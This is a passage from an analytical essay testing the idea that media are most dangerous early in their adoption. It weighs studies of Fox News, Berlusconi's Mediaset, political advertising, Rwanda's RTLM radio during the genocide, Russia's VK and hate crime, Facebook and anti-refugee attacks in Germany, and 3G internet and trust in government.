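| 2000 | 0.46 points | 58% | 0.42 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points | 27% | 0.53 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points | 28% | 1.00 point |

Fox's total effect grew almost fourteenfold between 2000 and 2008, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that a channel loses its influence as people become familiar with it. But its audience also roughly doubled in that time, and the channel moved to the right, judging by how closely its presenters' and guests' phrases matched those of Republicans in Congress. The study can't rule out that Fox's influence would have faded if its slant and audience had stayed the same.

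The third column might support the early-window hypothesis, because the persuasion rate halved between 2000 and 2004, and viewers could have become warier. But the most persuadable Democrats may have switched first, leaving a group that was harder to persuade, in which case the rate would fall without anyone learning to resist. The rate also stopped falling after 2004, and the last column shows that each extra minute came to have more effect on centrists.

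The 58% estimate is doubtful, since it is twice DellaVigna and Kaplan's highest estimate for the same election. It also fits badly with the rest of the table. The persuasion rate halved and the audience doubled, so the total should have stayed about the same, but it rose fourteenfold. Some of that growth comes from the model, in which viewers carry their changed views from one election to the next, but this can hardly account for so large a rise.

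The 2008 figure is hard to believe too. John McCain, the Republican candidate, won 45.7% of the vote. The figure implies that without Fox he would have won about 39%, less than Walter Mondale got in 1984 when he lost 49 states. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said the effects in later years were larger than he and Martin had expected. The direct estimate from channel positions deserves more trust than the simulated totals, but it covers 2008 in most detail, so it provides little evidence about the trend.

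MSNBC, a rival news channel that also started in 1996, had very different effects, which makes age look even less important. Its persuasion rates in the same three elections were 16%, 0% and 8%. It adopted a more liberal slant from about 2006, but Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that this lowered the Republican vote share by only 0.09 points in 2008, largely because few people watched it.

Ownership mattered more in their simulations. They estimated how far the vote would swing if a channel's owner went from slanting it to help one party as much as possible to doing the same for the other. In 2008 the swing would have been 16 points for Fox alone and 29 points for a single owner of Fox, CNN and MSNBC. This is a worst case, because an owner who cared only about votes would lose viewers and money. But DellaVigna and Kaplan's data also suggest that a channel has more influence when it has less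 competition. Ten extra channels in a town's cable package reduced the effect of Fox by 0.13 to 0.19 points, either because viewers heard other views or because fewer of them watched Fox.

### Votes cast a decade later

All these studies test for an effect at the time people were watching. In Italy, a television network affected elections long after most of the country could receive it.

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. Businessman Silvio Berlusconi got around this by having nominally separate stations show the same programmes at the same time. He launched his first channel in 1980 and had bought two competitors by 1984. That October, prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that his transmitters be disconnected. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, issued an emergency decree that legalised the simultaneous broadcasts.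 Berlusconi's network, later called Mediaset, reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990.

Throughout the 1980s, Berlusconi's Mediaset channels offered soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport. They had no news programmes until 1991, and Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, only in December 1993. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) tested whether places that received the channels first were more likely to vote for him. They used differences in reception caused by hills blocking the signal, as Wang did for Coughlin, and compared municipalities that were close together. Berlusconi inherited most of his 1985 transmitters from the local stations he bought, so he is unlikely to have chosen their locations with an election in mind.

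In a working paper, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) estimate that early access to Mediaset, Berlusconi's television network, raised his party's vote share by about 1 percentage point in 1994, when he first ran and won. The effect lasted for five elections, until 2008. It vanished in 2013, but the same places then gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first had Mediaset before age 10 or at 55 or older, two groups who watched a great deal of television.

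The researchers think the two groups came to support Berlusconi for different reasons. The children grew up to score lower on tests of reading and arithmetic and to take less interest in politics, and Berlusconi's simple language appealed to voters like that. Older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset added news programmes, which were strongly biased towards Berlusconi.

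Early exposure can therefore have political effects years later by changing what people are able or inclined to do. A child who was nine in 1985 could not vote until 1994, and younger children had to wait for later elections, which means much of the effect could not have appeared sooner. Older viewers' loyalty to the network could not help its owner politically until the network broadcast news and the owner had a party. Anyone looking for political harm in 1990, as the adoption window closed, would have found none.

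This partly supports the early-window hypothesis, because it gives a reason to worry about the first years even when they seem harmless. But it doesn't show that viewers were easier to influence when Mediaset was new. Places with early reception had a few more years of it, and extra years might have had the same effect at any time. The study also measures votes for a legal party, not deception or violence, and the programmes contained no political message. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) argues that the channels' legacy was mainly cultural, and that regulators who care about pluralism should look at the values in entertainment as well as at the news.

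Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner make a similar claim about American crime in *SuperFreakonomics*. Cities that got television early had about the same rates of violent crime beforehand as cities that got it late, they write, but by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early cities. Hennigan and her colleagues found no consistent rise in violence when television arrived, so if Levitt and Dubner are right, the effect must have come later, perhaps when the first children raised on television grew up. This is weaker evidence than the Italian study, because places that got television early were more urban, and violence rose in large American cities in the 1960s for many other reasons. According to Gentzkow's figures, the counties with the earliest television were 60% urban on average, compared with 26% for those that got it after the pause.

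### Why campaign advertisements do so little

Experiments on political advertising find much smaller effects than the studies of Fox. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments, randomly assigning 34,000 people to see a campaign advertisement or an unrelated one. According to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight small errors, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it was about by an average of 0.056 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

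Political advertising also had small or brief effects in other studies. *Does Advertising Exposure Affect Turnout?* (Ashworth and Clinton, 2006) found that heavy advertising in battleground states in 2000 did not increase turnout. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found in a field experiment that political advertisements had little effect on the vote, and they note that any effects usually fade fast. In 2006 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, let political scientists choose at random where and when his first television advertisements would run. His support rose sharply in those places but had fallen back about a week later.

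These results would make sense if viewers had learned to ignore advertisements after sixty years of them. But nobody ran an experiment on the first big television advertising campaign for president, Dwight Eisenhower's in 1952, so there is no early result to compare them with. The 2016 study contains a hint of a different kind of learning. In one version of the analysis, the effect on voting intentions shrank by 0.9 points a month during the campaign, although the result is borderline and another version does not confirm it. If the decline is real, the most likely reason is that voters knew more about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by the autumn, since television was no more familiar in October than in March.

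*Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Yale University's announcement of the study, quotes Coppock as saying that small effects could decide a close election.

An experiment with Fox viewers suggests that television's influence depends largely on how much people watch. In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead. By the end of the month these viewers had learned about events that Fox had barely covered and had become somewhat more moderate on subjects such as the pandemic and voting by post. Most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the changes had largely faded two months later.

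These viewers were mostly committed Republicans who had watched partisan news for years, yet watching a different channel for up to seven hours a week still changed some of their opinions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity makes an audience resistant. The short duration of these changes also helps explain why Fox could have a large effect when advertisements don't. The effect of a single message wears off in days or weeks, but a channel that people choose to watch every evening renews its effect before it fades.

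### Balance rules

American rules on political balance were stricter in television's early decades than they were later. Under the fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in 1949, radio and television stations had to cover controversial public issues and give a reasonable amount of time to opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, in a case about a Pennsylvania radio station that had broadcast a right-wing preacher's attack on a journalist and refused the journalist free time to reply. The FCC stopped enforcing it in 1987, arguing that it discouraged stations from covering controversy at all and that audiences now had plenty of other sources. Conservative talk radio spread quickly afterwards. The doctrine might well not have applied to Fox News, which people often blame on the repeal too, because it rested on the FCC's power to license stations that used the public airwaves,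 and a cable channel needs no such licence. Nobody has measured how much persuasion the doctrine prevented. The FCC still took some steps to protect diversity of news after the repeal. When the cable company Comcast took over NBC Universal, the FCC made it move independent news channels such as Bloomberg next to CNN and MSNBC in the channel line-up.

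## Hate radio in Rwanda, 1993–1994

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Soldiers and militias led the massacres, but hundreds of thousands of civilians joined in, often attacking their own neighbours. Throughout those months, presenters on the radio station RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines) called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

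RTLM is among the most familiar examples of dangerous media, but radio was not new in Rwanda. The state station, Radio Rwanda, had been broadcasting since the eve of independence in 1962, according to *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004), a study based on interviews with Rwandan listeners. In the 1991 census, 34% of households had a radio, so measured by ownership, radio was still being adopted in 1994. But radio was already most people's only source of news, because newspapers rarely reached the countryside and about half of Hutu household heads could not read. People without a set listened in bars, at markets or in a neighbour's house.

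### A new station on an old medium

RTLM itself had been on the air for only nine months when the genocide began. Hutu hardliners founded it in April 1993, during peace talks in a civil war that had started in 1990, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led by Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. The station began broadcasting in July 1993. It was privately owned, but President Juvénal Habyarimana was one of its strongest backers, and one of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the state agency that regulated the media. RTLM also shared staff, equipment and frequencies with Radio Rwanda, according to *Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019).

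Many listeners trusted RTLM more than the state station, Radio Rwanda, which had revealed little about how the war was going. One woman told Li that on the morning after the president's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM reported the news. RTLM's presenters joked, played popular songs and chatted as if to friends. They broadcast an interview with a senior rebel, after a long introduction that mocked him, and they sometimes withdrew accusations they had made on air, which made them seem honest.

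Many of the listeners Li interviewed remembered comparing stations, arguing about what they heard and doubting some of it. They had learned to distrust Radio Rwanda, and their distrust helped RTLM win them over. This weakens the idea that wary audiences are safe, because people who grow suspicious of one source may turn to a worse one.

RTLM also made use of listeners' old habits. Noël Hitimana had presented Radio Rwanda's dawn programme from the late 1970s, and farmers across the country knew him for greeting people and places by name. At RTLM he used the same friendly manner to threaten people. A few days before the genocide, he greeted an opposition journalist on air and joked about the man's death. Within days, somebody killed him.

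A defender of the early-window hypothesis could reply that each new kind of outlet has its own dangerous early period, even when the technology is old. Rwandans had listened to a stiff state broadcaster for thirty years, but they had no experience with a private station that mixed gossip with death threats. If people must learn to resist each style of broadcasting separately, RTLM reached them when they were least prepared.

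This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Every popular outlet is new at some point, so if the dangerous period restarts with each one, almost any harm will fall within such a period. The argument also requires evidence that outlets lose influence as they age. RTLM was on the air for only a year, which is too short to tell, and Fox News was still changing votes twelve years after its launch. The rival explanations require no such adjustment, because RTLM did the most harm during a civil war, after hardliners had taken over the government and were using the station to spread their message.

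### Counting the participants

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, made the first statistical estimate of how much violence RTLM caused. Comparing places on either side of a hill works well in Rwanda, which has hardly any flat land. RTLM also broadcast on FM, so the usual signal model fits it better than it fits the AM stations that carried Coughlin.

The station had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist, divided the country into squares 90 metres across and calculated which could receive a usable signal. This gave him the share of each village's area with reception, which averaged only 18.5%. RTLM's founders probably put the transmitters where they expected support, so he compared each village only with others in the same commune, a district of about ten villages. He also adjusted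 for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter.

For participation he used records from the gacaca courts, local courts that the government set up in 2001 to try the huge number of suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people as organisers, leaders or militia members, which he calls militia violence, and about 433,000 for killing or wounding as individuals. He was able to match the records with other data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. His main equation was

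$$\log(h_i) = \beta r_i + \gamma_c + \text{adjustments}$$

Here *h* is the number of people prosecuted in village *i*, *r* is the share of the village with reception, and *γ* stands for whatever the villages of commune *c* have in common. The estimate of *β* was about 0.5, so the courts prosecuted 62–69% more people in a village with full reception than in one with none. Few villages had full reception, so a more realistic comparison is an increase in coverage of one standard deviation, or 22.5 percentage points, which was associated with 12–13% more people prosecuted. But this estimate is imprecise, and in the version with the most adjustments its 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 24%.

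Radio reception in one village also seems to have led to violence in nearby villages. A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage among villages within ten kilometres was associated with about 48% more militia participants. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread for individual violence, and none over longer distances. Interviews with killers suggest that militia violence spread because militiamen drove in from the surrounding hills to lead large attacks and pressured local men to join.

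He then calculated how many people the courts would have prosecuted if nobody had been able to receive RTLM.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, counting only reception in the same village | 77,269 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia, including spread from nearby villages | 77,269 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual | 432,557 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
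| Total, including spread | 509,826 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

The estimate that RTLM led about 51,000 people to take part in the genocide has a standard deviation of more than 21,000, so plausible values run from roughly 9,000 to 93,000, or 2% to 18% of all participants. If deaths rose in proportion to participants, RTLM also caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

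To check whether radio in general was responsible, Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis with reception of Radio Rwanda and found no significant effect. This placebo test is weaker than it looks because its margin of error includes an effect about as large as RTLM's. Radio Rwanda was also not a harmless comparison, since Richards and colleagues point out that officials used both stations to incite and direct killings. Yanagizawa-Drott argues that Radio Rwanda was much less extreme, and that power struggles among its staff left it largely inactive in the first weeks.

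A household survey from 1999–2000 provides a better check because it does not rely on court data. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons, which is consistent with the killers' targeting of males. The survey did not record when or how the children died, but the pattern appeared only among families who had lived in the same village during the genocide.

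### Reception is not the same as listening

Gordon Danning argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) that the signal in a village is a poor guide to how many of its people heard the station. He wrote the article as an employee of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation with an interest in the conclusion. FIRE announced the article under the title *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*.

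Danning mainly argues that people and radios move. Men in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields, and Rwandan farmers often worked on hillsides, where reception is better than in the valleys. By Yanagizawa-Drott's measure, one village had reception in 5% of its area and another in the same commune in 13%, but people in both villages may have heard RTLM equally often if they all farmed the high ground. People also gathered wherever the signal was good. One militiaman would sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climb down and tell his neighbours what he had heard.

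Danning also finds it suspicious that 34% of households owned a radio when only about 20% of people could receive RTLM. But Radio Rwanda covered about 86% of the average village, so people had good reason to own a radio even where RTLM did not reach.

If people in villages with poor reception often heard the broadcasts anyway, exposure differed less between villages than measured reception did, which would usually make the measured effect too small. More seriously, Danning also points out that a government resettlement scheme had encouraged families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and that the choice between them may have depended on the terrain. Errors in measured reception would then vary with the terrain and could bias the result in either direction. Adjusting for altitude and ruggedness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

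Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to make predictions for the rest, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. The model correctly predicted which of two villages had more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% when radio reception was left out of the model.

An effect of 12% could hardly have improved the predictions, because the average village had 389 people prosecuted, with a standard deviation of 329, and most of that variation had nothing to do with radio. Yanagizawa-Drott's model explains 65% of the variation whether or not it includes RTLM. The test is good evidence that radio did not determine where the genocide was worst, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

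### What the killers said

In 2002, the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 convicted killers who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons, for research he summarises in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% of those who answered said it had not, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

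Prisoners may lie, and people don't always know what influenced them. But blaming the radio would have been an easy excuse, so it matters that only 15% said it had led them to take part. That figure is not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. This minority had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks. RTLM may have spurred them on, or they may have listened to it because they already hated Tutsis.

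Straus also noted that most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme broadcasts date mainly from mid-May onwards, too late to have caused the April killings. However, he had only 34 translated transcripts, four of them from the first month. Richards and colleagues have since listed 251 transcripts of RTLM in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and found no translation for 147 of them. The apparent gap between the killing and the worst broadcasts may partly reflect which tapes people recorded and translated.

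The connection is clearer in Kigali, where presenters named people and places, and attacks followed. The judgment in the later trial of RTLM's founders lists about ten such cases. Straus notes that even twenty times as many would be a tiny part of the genocide. He concludes that radio had marginal effects, mainly by encouraging hardliners and strengthening their position, and he kept this view in *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019).

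### How much of the estimate survives

Researchers disagree on how far RTLM's signal reached. Straus cites a technician who testified that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott's records list it as ten times as powerful. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) therefore re-examined RTLM's effect with new data on coverage and more accurate counts of participants. They found that killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but found no significant link between coverage and the number of people who took part.

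This result casts doubt on the figure of 51,000 perpetrators. Finding no significant link does not prove that there was no effect, and Yanagizawa-Drott's own margin of error already allowed for a very small one. But better data should have made a real effect of 10% easier to detect. His estimate for militias may be more accurate than his total, since the interviews also describe militias spreading violence from hill to hill. The estimated spread between villages is the least certain part because it depends on accurate coverage data for a whole neighbourhood.

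The finding that violence began earlier where people could hear RTLM is better supported, and it fits one of Straus's comparisons. When he assumed the broadcast range that the technician had described, most of the areas within it were among those where killing started first, but so were many areas outside it. However, Mount Muhe is in the home region of leading Hutu extremists, who might have started killing early even without a radio station.

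None of these studies can show what RTLM would have done in a peaceful country. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) made this point about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's work, arguing that comparing villages amid wider violence can't refute Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only in that context.

### Persuasion, coordination and permission

RTLM could increase violence without changing anyone's opinion of Tutsis. Some broadcasts tried to persuade listeners with reports of rebel atrocities and claims that Tutsis planned to enslave or kill the Hutu majority. Others helped coordinate people who were already willing to kill. Presenters announced where people were hiding and read out the number plates of fleeing cars. One survivor told Li that groups of up to 100 people listened outdoors and used the news to plan the next day's searches.

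The station also made clear that the new government would not protect Tutsis or punish anyone who killed them and took their property. It threatened Hutus who refused to take part, treating them as accomplices of the enemy. Listeners had good reason to believe the threat, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of moderate Hutus.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa, 2009), a draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, modelled the broadcasts as a public signal to listeners about whether they would gain from taking part in violence. Because the signal was public, each listener knew that others had heard it and might act on it. Suppose that five of a village's 100 men will attack Tutsis whatever anyone else does. Another 15 will join once ten men are taking part, and 40 more once 20 are. Without a broadcast, only five attack. If a broadcast persuades five others, the 15 join, then the 40,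 bringing the total to 65.

But if a militia would have arrived a week later and recruited the same five men, the broadcast brought the massacre forward without making it larger. This would explain why Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that radio affected when the violence started but not how many people took part. They suggest that RTLM helped create a critical mass of killers in some places. An earlier start could still have led to many deaths, because it left people less time to escape.

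Radio played little part in starting the killing in the commune of Maraba, where reception was poor. According to Danning's summary of research by Omar McDoom, nothing happened for almost two weeks after the president's death. Then the country's new president visited, and the killing began the next day. Within four days, most of the local Tutsis were dead.

Skepticism protects listeners only against persuasion. Somebody who disbelieved every atrocity story on RTLM could still learn from the station where the militia was going and what the people in power would let him do. An experienced listener might understand this information better than a new one. Li found that many Rwandans knew some of the news was false, but that killers still planned their days around the broadcasts.

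The evidence that the broadcasts coordinated violence and gave people permission for it is stronger than the evidence that they persuaded listeners. Militia violence increased sharply only where most of a village had reception, as we would expect if people acted when they knew others were listening too. In some German towns, Nazi propaganda backfired, which showed that some listeners had changed their minds. Nobody has found a similar effect in Rwanda.

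The best evidence that the broadcasts persuaded listeners comes from differences in schooling. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the effect of full coverage was about half as strong in communes where the primary education rate was only six percentage points, or one standard deviation, higher. He suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers, of which Rwanda had at least 30. Coughlin's attacks on Roosevelt likewise had less effect where more people could read. But the Rwandan result relies on the same disputed data as the overall estimate, and literate people may have differed in other ways.

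Danning accepts that some broadcasts helped people who were already killing, but argues that this is different from inspiring ordinary people to hate. The Rwandan evidence largely supports him. That doesn't mean RTLM was less dangerous, because a station that helps a few hundred organised men find their victims can do terrible harm without persuading anyone.

### A radio drama about reconciliation

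Ten years after the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested radio messages meant to reduce prejudice and conflict in Rwanda. In the year-long field experiment reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), some communities listened to a soap opera about two fictional villages in conflict, with storylines about prejudice, violence and trauma. Others listened to a soap opera about health. This comparison separates the effect of the message from the effect of meeting regularly to enjoy a radio programme.

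Paluck found that the reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought other people approved of, on subjects such as intermarriage and speaking out against the majority, but did little to alter their personal beliefs. It also changed behaviour. At the end of the study, Paluck's team gave each group a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. The groups that had followed the health drama tended to hand them to a local leader, while the reconciliation groups were more willing to argue and to manage them together. Discussion within the groups seems to have been part of how the drama worked.

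These listeners had decades of experience with radio, and many had lived through RTLM, so if familiarity made people immune, the drama should have had no effect. Familiarity may help explain why their beliefs hardly changed, but beliefs about violence and trust are hard to change anyway. The result also may not apply to 1994, because the drama encouraged people to cooperate with their neighbours, which is much less demanding than killing.

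### Rules, jamming and the trials

Rwanda had rules against what RTLM was doing, but nobody could enforce them. In its agreement with the government, the station had promised not to incite hatred or violence. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, twice summoned its managers and warned them about their broadcasts, but they had the president's support and carried on. Soldiers murdered Rucogoza on 7 April 1994, the first full day of the genocide.

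The United Nations had peacekeepers in the country but no station of its own. Grzyb notes in *The media's role in Genocide Against Tutsi is still contested* that its broadcasting equipment never arrived, so moderate Hutu leaders could not use it to reply. The peacekeepers' commander, Roméo Dallaire, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. American officials decided against it, citing Rwanda's sovereignty, freedom of speech and a cost of about $4 million. "Radios don't kill people. People kill people," one senior defence official said, according to The Nation.

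The Nation's article calls the idea that jamming could have prevented the genocide a fantasy. This is probably true of the genocide as a whole, since the army and the militias had other ways to communicate. Jamming might have delayed the killing in some places and made it harder to hunt people down in Kigali. But it would have had to start within days of the president's death, because most of the victims were dead by mid-May.

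In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted Nahimana and another founder of RTLM, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, of genocide, incitement to genocide and crimes against humanity. It convicted Hassan Ngeze, the editor of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*, in the same trial. No international court had convicted media figures of such crimes since Nuremberg.

Appeal judges overturned part of the verdict in 2007. They upheld Nahimana's convictions for incitement and persecution, but only for broadcasts after 6 April 1994, and cut his sentence from life to 30 years. They reversed Barayagwiza's convictions over RTLM because prosecutors had not proved that he still controlled its staff after that date, though he remained guilty of other crimes. The judges did not accept that the broadcasts of 1993 and early 1994 had substantially contributed to the killings. They reasoned that the more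 time passed between a broadcast and a murder, the more likely it was that something else had caused the murder.

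## Social media, 2005–2026

Users supply most of the content on social media, and a company's software determines who sees it. According to the Pew Research Center, 5% of American adults used social media in 2005, half in 2011 and about two-thirds in 2015, so the adoption window in the United States ran from about 2005 to 2015. It came later in some poorer countries, such as Myanmar, where few people had internet access before 2014.

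A few private companies ran the largest platforms throughout this period. In the United States, Section 230 left them largely free to write their own rules. YouTube has banned hate speech since at least 2006, Facebook since at least 2012 and Twitter since 2015 (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*). The companies therefore had written rules during much of the time that people were adopting social media, but they employed few people to enforce them until after the 2016 American election.

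### Hate crime in Russia

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network much like Facebook, in October 2006, while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Most early users were Durov's fellow students, who then brought in friends and relatives from their home towns. Cities that happened to send many students to the university in Durov's years therefore adopted VK sooner, and still had more users in 2011.

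Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used this accident as a natural experiment. Richer cities, or those with more interest in technology, may send more students to Saint Petersburg, so the researchers adjusted for the number each city sent a few years before and after Durov's cohort. They then compared hate crimes in 625 cities from 2007 to 2015, using records from SOVA, an independent Russian organisation that monitors such crimes.

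Across all cities, VK had no clear effect on hate crime, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed, which Bursztyn and colleagues measured by the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. In the city where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users meant about 22% more hate crime victims, while extra users made no difference where Rodina had won almost no votes. The pattern was strongest for attacks by several people, which suggests that VK helped people who already hated minorities find each other.

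VK also seems to have changed some people's minds. In 2018 the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities, using a method that lets people admit to an unpopular opinion in private. Everyone saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. For a random half, the list included an extra statement about feeling "annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with it, which was 38%. Only 33% admitted it when asked directly. In cities with 10% more VK users, hostility measured by the list method was about 9.5% higher, but the hostility people admitted when asked directly was no higher.

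So where VK was more popular, people were more hostile to minorities and less willing to say so. Anyone judging by what people said in public would have concluded that the norm against xenophobia was holding.

Bursztyn and colleagues also split the hate-crime results into three periods, which gives a rare chance to see whether a medium's effect on violence fell as the medium got older.

| Period | Age of VK | Change in victims for 10% more VK users, most nationalist city | 95% interval |
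|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 0–3 years | +19% | +1% to +45% |
| 2010–2012 | 3–6 years | +16% | 0% to +40% |
| 2013–2015 | 6–9 years | +1% | −16% to +13% |

These estimates decline as the early-window hypothesis predicts. They are the best support for it in the research on social media, but they are not strong. The intervals overlap so much that the true effect could have stayed the same throughout. The researchers also measured each city's VK use only once, in 2011. If the cities that started late had caught up by 2015, the 2011 figures would no longer show which cities were more exposed, and the estimated effect would shrink even if VK was as dangerous as before.

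Russian policing changed too. By SOVA's count, racist murders peaked in 2008 and fell by more than half within two years, as the police arrested members of the most violent neo-Nazi gangs. If VK had helped those gangs to organise, its effect would fade once they were in prison, regardless of what other users had learned. The hostile attitudes were still there in 2018, when VK was almost twelve years old.

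### Attacks on refugees in Germany

More than a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and early 2017, two charities recorded 3,335 incidents directed at refugees, from graffiti to arson and assault. Facebook was then over ten years old. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had more Facebook followers than any other German party and let anyone post on its page.

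Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, counted the posts mentioning refugees on the AfD's page each week and compared attacks on refugees across 4,466 municipalities. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places where more people used the page. Hannover and Bochum, for example, differ in use of the page by about one standard deviation. The gap between the attack rates of two such cities was wider in a week of heavy posting than in a quiet week, by 35% of the national average. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

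People who use the AfD's page are likely to dislike refugees already, so this pattern alone doesn't show that Facebook contributed. The two economists therefore repeated the analysis using followers of Nutella's German page as a measure of general Facebook use, and got similar results. They also found that the link between posts and attacks disappeared in weeks with a major Facebook outage and during local internet failures.

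The evidence from outages is weaker than it first appears. The 2019 draft includes 313 cases in which a municipality lost much of its internet access for a week. There were 3,335 attacks over almost half a million municipality-weeks, so an average set of 313 would have contained about two, and this result depends on the absence of a couple of attacks. The Facebook outages affected the whole country and so cover many more municipality-weeks, but there were only eight. When the researchers repeatedly picked eight other weeks at random, about 5% of the draws gave a result at least as strong. Facebook's outages in those years also tended to last hours, so it is surprising that they could weaken the link for a whole week. In the published article, *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) still rely on both kinds of outage and conclude that social media can help violent crime to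 spread.

In Germany too, hostility towards refugees came first, and Müller and Schwarz don't argue that Facebook created it. But once they accounted for use of the AfD's Facebook page, the local vote for the party did not predict where attacks on refugees rose. Hostility and Facebook use together therefore explain more than hostility alone.

In a later study, which Bursztyn and colleagues summarise, the same two economists found that American counties with many Twitter users had more anti-Muslim hate crime, but only after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015. The effect came from places that already had nationalist groups. Twitter was nine years old by then. A leading politician had started posting about Muslims, while Twitter's users were no less experienced than before.

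### Mobile internet and trust in government

The widest study of the adoption period, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019), covers 116 countries. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first that let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya matched maps of 3G coverage to Gallup interviews with 840,537 people between 2008 and 2017, and followed each region as its coverage improved.

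Over the decade, 39% of the people in an average region gained access to 3G, and the share who had confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points because of it, from an average of 51%. This works out as a persuasion rate of roughly

$$\frac{0.025}{0.39 \times 0.51} \approx 0.13$$

About 13% of the people who trusted their government stopped trusting it when 3G reached their area. The rate must be higher among those who used 3G, since not everyone in range had a smartphone.

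Confidence had not been falling in these regions before 3G arrived. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, had no such effect. Frequent lightning makes networks more expensive to build and maintain, so the economists also used lightning strikes to predict where 3G would come late. They found similar results.

The changes were larger in European elections. Coverage grew by 53 percentage points in an average region, which reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by about 2 points.

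Not all of this was harmful, because many people with 3G learned something true about their government. Confidence in government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, it rose. After real corruption scandals, people with 3G were quicker to conclude that their government was corrupt. The populists' gains are harder to explain this way, because accurate news about a bad government should also have helped its non-populist opponents. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test whether false stories contributed, though they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread them through WhatsApp in Brazil's 2018 election.

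The most useful result for the early-window hypothesis is that the effect of 3G on confidence stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2017, while mobile internet went from rare to common. The effect should have shrunk if users had been learning to discount what they read.

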